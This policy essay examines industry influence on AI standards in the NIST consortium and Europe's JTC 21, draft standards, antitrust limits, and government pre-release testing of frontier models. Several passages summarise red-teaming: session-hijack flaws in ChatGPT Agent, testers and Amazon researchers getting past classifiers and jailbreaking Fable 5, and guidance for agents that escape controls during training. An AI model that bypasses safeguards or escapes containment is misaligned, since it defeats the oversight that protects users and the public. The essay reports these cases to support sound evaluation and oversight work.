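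Little of this is visible in the Consortium because its records are private, but there is better evidence from Europe. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in education and the workplace, and leaves much of the technical detail to private standards organizations. A company that follows a standard approved by the European Commission can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Two of these organizations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the job of writing the standards to a committee called JTC 21.

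CEN and CENELEC don't publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they belonged to it. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

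The European figure is close to the Consortium's 52% for companies, including consultancies, but the European sample counts people while NIST's list counts organizations. Large companies might make up a larger share of the Consortium if NIST counted people, because they can afford bigger teams.

The European sample is also incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, put it at more than 300. The sample may also be biased, because consultants looking for clients have an obvious reason to list a committee seat online. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such bias, which seems too confident. Its figures for national committees, which send delegations to JTC 21 and hold the votes there, are more reliable because they come from published lists.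 Industry had more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 members in Britain.

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted, in written answers that Corporate Europe Observatory quoted, that industry still represented the majority of participants. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a survey of the committee's working groups had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or fewer company employees may have answered the questionnaire. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders can't settle the question because the results are on a closed platform and the Commission has no official statistics of its own.

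How participants act matters more than how many there are, and the European evidence on this is more troubling. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands and made much the same point, and that the expert then realized they "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organization BEUC, also recalled employees of one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

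This evidence comes from interviews, some of them anonymous, and a campaign group chose what to print. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, is better documented. A Microsoft employee edited the standard. According to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard under the AI Act. But the standard deals with risk to the organization, whereas the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert thought the standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

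That attempt failed after experts on JTC 21 objected. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the two ideas of risk and ruled the standard unsuitable for that part of the Act. The episode supports the critics' view that whoever writes the first text can build in assumptions that suit companies. It also shows that a public authority can stop such a text if it has the power to refuse it and staff who read it closely. The European Commission (2025) had several officials following the work, "much more than usual". NIST's zero drafts are headed for private standards organizations, and no American law gives an agency the same final check on whether those standards protect the public.

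The EU also funds some of the outsiders through annual grants for standards work on all subjects, averaging €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, which has helped issue at least ten editions of a public newsletter about AI standards. Neither organization has a vote on the committee, and the Commission concedes that groups like them still struggle with the cost and length of the process. Even so, this is more help than NIST can give under the Consortium's contract.

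Openness is a weakness in both Europe and the United States. JTC 21's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else is taking part without consent, and in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman treated the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership as an unresolved problem. Her decision that November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She judged that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, but she urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. NIST did publish the names of the Consortium's founding members, but nobody comparable to the Ombudsman has published a review of how the Consortium works.

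There is good evidence that companies have tried to steer European AI standards and sometimes met resistance. There is less evidence that they have steered the Consortium. Companies form a majority of its members, NIST depends on them for models and expertise, and civil society lost at least one argument about the agenda. No public document shows a company weakening a Consortium text over other members' objections, but the drafts and minutes that might show this are private. The clearest outside steering on record came from the White House, whose 2025 plan gave the Consortium its new purpose of promoting AI. Many companies probably welcomed this change, but that doesn't show they caused it.

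### Whether the builders have to be there

The Commission responds to complaints about industry's influence by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know the technology, many of whom work for the companies. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, which can protect people only if the methods in them are practical to carry out. The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

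A task group that wants to measure how much a model helps a novice make a weapon needs to know how developers remove safeguards for testing and which shortcuts invalidate a result. Only some of that knowledge is confined to the companies. METR, Apollo Research and several university laboratories were also founding members, and they specialize in evaluating models.

The argument is also much stronger for technical decisions than for decisions about acceptable risk. Engineers can work out how to measure uplift, or how often a hiring system rejects qualified women. But deciding how much uplift is too much, or how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, means judging who should bear a risk, and building the system gives a company no special authority to make that judgment. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepted that private bodies have some advantage in settling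 technical details, but she objected to giving them decisions about fundamental rights. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises a similar worry that industry's part in setting European standards could dilute the limits on systems that act on their own.

In practice the two kinds of decision are hard to separate, because the choice of test often determines what counts as harm. If a task group measures only whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice, its results won't include a tenant whom a screening program wrongly rejects. Civil society members are most useful when a group is deciding what to measure, which is when Oduro made her request.

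## What the consortium produces, and how guidance becomes a standard

The second condition for effective oversight is that convening produces usable standards, with repeatable results and a clear threshold for failure. NIST's early plans were a step toward such standards. At its November 2023 workshop, NIST promised guidelines, benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, and environments for running tests. It offered its biology consortia as a model. One of them, Genome in a Bottle, provides human genomes that have already been characterized in detail, so a laboratory can sequence one and check the accuracy of its equipment against the known result. The AI equivalent would be a test whose results mean the same thing regardless of who runs it.

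### What the groups have delivered

By December 2024 the Consortium had worked in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red teaming, and model safety and security. NIST gave three examples of results that members presented at that month's plenary, none of them on synthetic content. In May 2026 NIST announced six task groups, and it has since added at least one more, Task Group 8, which deals with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

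| Work | Expected or reported product | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting template (2024) | Findings on a form for sharing data about managing generative AI risks | Template |
| Chemical and biological research (2024) | Ways to improve tests of whether a model helps with such weapons | Guidance on measurement |
| Safeguards (2024) | Assessment of the difficulties in preventing misuse | Guidance |
| Testing zero draft (2026) | Framework for checking whether a system meets its requirements | Draft standard |
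| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity (2026) | Tool kit for a NIST program that assesses AI's risks and impacts | Measurement method |
| Evaluation and Measurement Methods (2026) | Ranked gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Guidance for researchers |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (2026) | Remedies for misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks | Technical research |
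| AI Documentation Cards (2026) | Forms for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Template |
| Chemical and Biological Security (2026) | Shared lessons about measurement | Guidance |
| Task Group 8 (2026) | Discussion of how to monitor and contain agents | Guidance |

NIST's descriptions of this work don't set a maximum level of risk for developers. A finished test wouldn't lead to a verdict on any company's model either, because NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products under the Consortium.

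Task Group 8 has contributed to the most concrete safety document so far. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. On October 16 the Center, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape their controls during training or testing. Members of the task group commented on the text, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

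The practices were published five months after the workshop, which is quick and supports the argument that convening can keep pace with the technology. They are also fairly demanding. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, build ways to stop them fast, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. But according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should start or resume work when "leadership is satisfied". A company could therefore follow all ten practices and restart a dangerous agent without anyone outside the company agreeing that it was safe.

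### One draft standard, step by step

The zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the most relevant to whether outsiders can check an AI system. Suppose a hospital buys a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The seller verifies the system by showing that it meets the specification its engineers worked from. The hospital validates it by showing that it suits the hospital's own patients and staff. Either may use testing, which NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines narrowly as measuring specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure. Evaluation is the general term for all three.

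NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. That committee may propose it to SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the international standards organizations ISO and IEC.

| Step | Date or status |
|---|---|
| NIST announces the zero drafts project | March 2025 |
| NIST publishes an outline for TEVV | July 2025 |
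| Deadline for comments to shape the first draft | September 12, 2025 |
| NIST publishes draft text | Still to come on July 30, 2026 |
| NIST revises the text after more comments | Still to come |
| INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42 | Still to come |
| National standards bodies vote on taking up the project, then on the text | Still to come |
| ISO and IEC publish the standard, and organizations choose whether to adopt it | Still to come |

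The TEVV standard is still at an early stage. A year after the outline appeared, NIST's project page listed nothing further for it, and there has been no sign of a draft since. ISO says a standard generally takes about three years from proposal to publication. If NIST had submitted a text in December 2026, the standard might have appeared around the end of 2029, several generations of models later.

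The Consortium plays a smaller part in this than its task group's name suggests. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists it as one of four channels for advice, alongside email, listening sessions and another working group. Once NIST submits the text, it gives up control and expects no more influence over the final TEVV standard than a typical contributor to a national delegation has.

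NIST wants a general framework in which each organization defines its own objectives, turns them into requirements and picks its methods, so the standard won't specify which tests the hospital should run or how many urgent cases the system may miss. NIST has good reasons for this. Test methods are changing quickly, nobody can generally prove mathematically that a large model meets a specification, and results become outdated as systems and their surroundings change. A general framework should also stay useful longer than a particular test.

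But two hospitals could both follow this standard, use different tests and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The standard would help them explain what they did, so a reader could see why they disagreed. It wouldn't give an overseer the common result or definition of failure that the second condition requires.

Business strongly supports flexibility. In its comment on the outline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the zero draft process and said voluntary standards could adapt to rapid change while ensuring accountability. NIST often takes the same approach in its other work on evaluation. In August 2026 it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all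 tests".

NIST can run a common test when it wants to. In July 2026 it launched a program that uses shared metrics to score models on datasets kept hidden so that developers can't train on the answers. That is much closer to Genome in a Bottle. But the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. They measure how well a model performs, not how dangerous it is.

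### The documentation draft

The other zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is further along. It provides templates that developers can use to describe a dataset or model for the public. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) identifies it as the first document the project has released, and NIST took comments on it until September 16, 2026.

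The text uses "shall" only to define conformity. A company may ignore the document, but if it claims to conform, the claim is valid only if it has met every requirement. This is a modest constraint, because a false claim could count as deceptive advertising.

Amironesei and Dunietz cover only datasets and models, although the task group's remit includes whole AI systems. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, so the form does not cover a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, even though that filter may be the main safeguard against harmful responses. They judged that practice in documenting whole systems was too immature to standardize and left it to future work. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology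 calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The Center had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. It asked NIST to at least acknowledge that the subject was important and commit to addressing it later, so the July draft meets part of its request.

### The misuse guidance and its missing threshold

The Center wrote NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Comparing its two drafts shows that the guidance once came closer to setting limits.

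In Practice 2.1 of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST asked each developer to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable and to define a threshold for each kind of threat, weighing the model's benefits against the danger. NIST listed these thresholds among the documents a company could share to show that it had followed the practice. A company that shared its thresholds would still have chosen them itself, but outsiders could have criticized the choice and noticed when a model crossed one.

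The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) replaced that practice, dropping the instruction to define thresholds. It advised developers to match safeguards to a model's expected capabilities and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". It still had some stopping points. For example, it advised developers to adjust or halt work on a model that might be stolen if the model's safety depended on keeping it secret.

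Meanwhile, the guidance on measurement expanded. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft, highlighted new appendices on ways to measure misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cybersecurity.

It isn't clear who wanted the threshold removed. NIST had received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes technology companies and universities, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, but didn't say which. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also saw some of its advice in the new text. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to recommend that companies decide which levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure their models' risk. Otherwise, a company that already knows its model's score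 can set the limit just above it.

NIST stopped taking comments on its updated guidelines for managing misuse risk on March 15, 2025, and doesn't appear to have published a final version. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists them as still in consultation.

### Measuring a risk and limiting it

Suppose testers want to know how much an AI model helps novices with one step in making a weapon. They choose a harmless substitute for that step and give it to 100 novices without the model and 100 with it. Ten succeed without the model and 25 with it, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points.

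A measurement standard would specify the task, the time allowed, and what kind of people to recruit and how many. A threshold would set the maximum acceptable uplift. If the threshold were 10 points, this model would seem to exceed it.

The result is uncertain, though, because testing another 200 people would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 5.3 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, so the data are compatible with an uplift of about 5 to 25 points. Because that range includes the threshold of 10, the data don't settle whether the uplift is above or below it. A threshold therefore needs a rule for whether the developer or its critics get the benefit of the doubt. Choosing that rule, like choosing the number 10, is a judgment about acceptable risk.

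With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to about 12 to 18 points, and the developer can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse. A measurement standard that required large groups would make that excuse much harder to use, even if the standard set no limit. This is the best reason to take the Consortium's kind of work seriously. But a company that wanted to avoid a clear answer could argue for a small sample because it costs less.

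Groups that work by consensus find it easier to agree on a measurement than on a limit. If five developers had models that scored 4, 7, 9, 14 and 20 points on an agreed test, all five could accept the test because it wouldn't require any of them to change its product. A limit of 10 would keep two models off the market, and their developers would object. Only a limit of 20 or more would give none of the five a reason to object, and it would restrain none of them. Consensus in ISO doesn't require unanimity, but it does require dealing with sustained opposition from any important interest, which surely includes a leading developer.

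Private standards bodies agree on limits in other fields, such as how much current may leak from an electrical appliance. Engineers have long known how to measure that current and how it affects people. Supporters can fairly argue that AI is at an earlier stage and that limits will follow once the measurements are good enough. The misuse guidance fits this argument poorly, because NIST first asked for thresholds in it and later removed the request.

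### Antitrust

Competing developers also have a legal reason to avoid shared limits. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can agree on how to measure uplift and each remain free to sell whatever they like. But agreeing on a maximum means promising one another to keep certain products off the market, and agreeing on a pause means promising to compete less for a while.

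A safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that such an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress.

AI companies now face such a claim. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may well fail, since people can hold the same opinion without having agreed to act on it. But it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of any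 joint discussion of limits.

A government convener can reduce the danger by setting the agenda, inviting customers and critics, writing the text itself and leaving each company to decide separately whether to follow it. NIST says its consortia deal with "pre-competitive" problems, meaning those that rivals can work on together before they compete over products. Test methods fit that description well, unlike release dates.

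An official's presence doesn't make an agreement legal, however. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices pointed out that government officials had known of their program. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had not authorized it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a sensible middle course, because guidance could clarify which conversations are legally safe, whereas a broad exemption might let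 companies coordinate prices or launches in the name of safety.

Antitrust law explains less about NIST's own caution. In its 2024 misuse draft, NIST asked each developer to choose its own thresholds, which required no agreement between rivals. NIST could also recommend a limit itself, and companies that separately decided to follow it would face much less antitrust risk than companies that had negotiated it.

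### How a voluntary standard can bite

Companies can lose business by ignoring a voluntary standard, most clearly when governments require it of their suppliers. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, is now compulsory for many federal contractors. NIST had no power to impose the controls, but federal buyers could make them a condition of sale.

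AI purchasing may go the same way. In 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, evaluators would assess bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", along with anything else the government chose. The Center is also helping the agency select tests. A buyer can set a failing score and refuse the product, which a consensus body finds very difficult to do. But the clause would reach only companies that want federal business, and the buyer's priorities may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

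A private customer can use the same method. A bank might require its AI supplier to complete NIST's documentation forms, and could sue for breach of contract if the answers were false. Insurers could ask for the forms before offering cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the nuclear industry, where insurers, courts and credit rating agencies increasingly judge operators by how well they govern risk, beyond the legal minimum. The paper draws a lesson for AI from this research, but doesn't show that AI insurers already behave that way.

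Kierans and colleagues go further, arguing that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in negligence law, which lets people recover damages for harm caused by carelessness. They reason that US courts consider what would have been reasonable as well as what was common. Their example is a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. If a receiver costs $100 and cuts the chance of losing a $50,000 cargo by one percentage point, it prevents $500 in losses on average, so going without one is hard to defend.

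A victim's lawyer could similarly use a published test by asking why a developer skipped it when the developer's own industry helped write it. A court may treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care but is not bound by it. The victim must also show that skipping the test caused the harm, and the lawsuit comes only after that harm has happened. A developer can also use a weak standard in its defense. If the standard covers only procedure, showing that the developer followed every step does little to help the court decide whether releasing the model was reasonable.

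### Harmonised standards in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an approved, or "harmonised", standard is presumed to comply. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance by other means. Negligence law offers no such certainty, because a developer learns only after an accident whether a court thinks it did enough.

However, a late standard can delay the law. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. The standards bodies missed their deadlines, and the European Commission gave the lack of finished standards as a main reason for postponing the duties. In June 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that most concern the Center, and the EU relies on a voluntary code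 of practice to explain what developers should do under those rules.

A company that prefers no rules could therefore gain from slow committee work, although that doesn't show any company caused the delay. American developers have less reason to stall the TEVV draft, since no federal safety duty depends on its completion.

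## What government learns by testing models under voluntary agreements

The Center can test a model long before anyone finishes a standard for testing it, as long as the developer gives it access. Supporters of voluntary collaboration have some of their best evidence on access, the third condition for effective oversight. Government testers have seen parts of some AI systems that customers don't see, and companies have fixed flaws the testers found.

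### How an agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. These let NIST receive each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST also planned to work with what is now the UK AI Security Institute to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

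Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. By then the Center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", so officials want to learn about more than the models' dangers from the tests.

An evaluation begins when the developer supplies a model, often in several versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected. Testers need both protected and unprotected versions. Suppose they put 100 dangerous requests to a protected model and get two useful answers. The model might be unable to answer the rest, or a filter might be blocking its answers. If the unprotected version gives 80 useful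 answers, the testers know that the model is dangerous and that the public's safety depends on the filter, so they can concentrate on attacking the filter.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which presumably matters when the test questions themselves would reveal what the government knows about weapons or weaknesses in computer networks. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the Center convenes. This gives a small unit access to specialists it could not employ itself.

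The Center then reports flaws to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. When NIST announced in May 2026 that the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, it didn't say how many took place before release, whose models they covered or how many led to a change.

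### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

The best evidence that testing changes products comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that the Center found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

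The Center used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked. But its team attacked the system after release, so the flaws appear to have been in a product people were already using. This is good evidence for continuing access, which OpenAI thought could yield more than a single test before launch, but weaker evidence that pre-deployment evaluation catches problems in time.

From May 2025, British testers tried to get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policies and models with some protections removed, and let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor users' requests. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of attack.

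The British testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. OpenAI says the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Anyone developing an attack that worked against the whole system would probably have set off enough warnings to get banned. The testers were exempt from such bans and had other advantages a real attacker would lack, which made the test harder for OpenAI to pass.

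Anthropic gave US and British government testers several versions of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful exchanges. The testers found several ways past them. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but one led it to restructure its safeguards substantially, because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem.

These accounts are fairly credible because the companies were describing weaknesses in their own products, and both governments endorsed the accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) called the improvements "concrete" and referred readers to the companies' posts. The UK AI Security Institute did the same, and said its work was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

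Still, the companies chose the examples, and neither mentioned any recommendation it had turned down. Anthropic also credited most findings to "government red-teamers" without separating the Americans from the British, so readers can't tell how much the Center contributed.

The companies also had good reason to make these fixes. A break-in through ChatGPT Agent would have hurt OpenAI's customers and sales, and the repair took a day. Neither account describes a company postponing a launch or giving up a profitable feature because of a test. There is strong evidence that government testers can help a willing developer, but little evidence of what developers do when following the advice would be expensive.

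### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set out a more formal process. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models.

Under the order, a participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen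 their defenses. Because the partners get access before the public, the government could see a model well over a month before its public release.

The order also provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. As far as this order is concerned, a developer can therefore decline to take part and still release its model.

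The designation depends on hacking ability, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The Center could still examine such a model under its own agreements. The order does not name the Center, but it requires the officials in charge to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. An extra assessor would take time, but it would add a check without giving up secrecy, because government agencies would still make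 the final decision.

The Congressional Research Service raised more practical doubts. The framework could miss important models if developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short. The service also noted that the order relies on existing funds, and that collecting sensitive details about the most capable models gives hackers another target.

### Releases in the summer of 2026

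Two releases ran into government intervention before officials had finished the framework.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
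| June 26 | OpenAI limits its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls on Anthropic's models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 9 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-5.6 to the public |

GPT-5.6 is the closest public example of a government test affecting a release. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans in advance. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was starting with a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners, that the Center evaluated the model, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

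OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. He said the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were involved in the approval. Reuters' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* cited an Axios report that approval came after more testing and meetings.

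The government didn't just accept the company's own assessment. The Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded the model did not cross its internal risk threshold, yet officials still wanted a restricted release. This is a point in the supporters' favor, since independent judgment means little if it always matches the developer's.

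But officials asked for the restriction while the evaluation was still under way, so they weren't responding to the final result. Their concerns may have prolonged the 13-day wait or led OpenAI to change its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell because there is no public account of what those concerns were. No public case clearly shows a government test result delaying or altering a release.

The arrangement is also hard to call voluntary in the ordinary sense. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to take two models offline, so OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it keeps useful tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks. Altman also confirmed that he and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI,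 which would give the government a financial interest in the success of a company whose models it tests.

Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to show how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It complained that the order did not specify the national security concern, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

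Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. When the company repeated the work with less capable models, including some from competitors, those models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic said researchers at the Center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards on a model the government had effectively removed from the market.

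Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to judge such a finding. Anthropic pointed out that governments have no common standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would score low on added ability.

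A scale like this would help testers and officials interpret what they find. But Anthropic did not mention the Consortium when it described the project, even though NIST set up the Consortium to develop this kind of shared measurement. The companies whose safeguards would be scored are writing the first draft of the scale.

Anthropic delayed another release in November 2026, this time by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that researchers would use the time to develop new protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He was describing the company's own judgment, so the delay isn't evidence that a government test stopped a release.

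### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its August 1 deadline but still had not published it a month later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company had taken part. The public learned from Altman that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, a process he called "productive".

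Secrecy caused difficulties for companies too. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials planned to brief selected companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A developer left out of the briefings would struggle to decide whether to join a program whose terms it couldn't read. According to the same report, people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, so it may have changed little for companies with existing agreements.

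The lack of information had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by September 3. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported criticism from Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of government power. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits the summer's events better than the order's disclaimer, since OpenAI waited for officials' approval before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

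The case for some secrecy is reasonable. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so publishing the details could help attackers or let developers train their models on the questions.

Semafor's commentary *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the main purpose of the framework is to give the government an early look at new cyber capabilities, so that it can use them and defend against them. Any government would want to keep what it learns private. The commentary also expresses doubt that anyone can certify a general-purpose model as safe. On this view, critics want the framework to certify safety, which officials did not design it to do.

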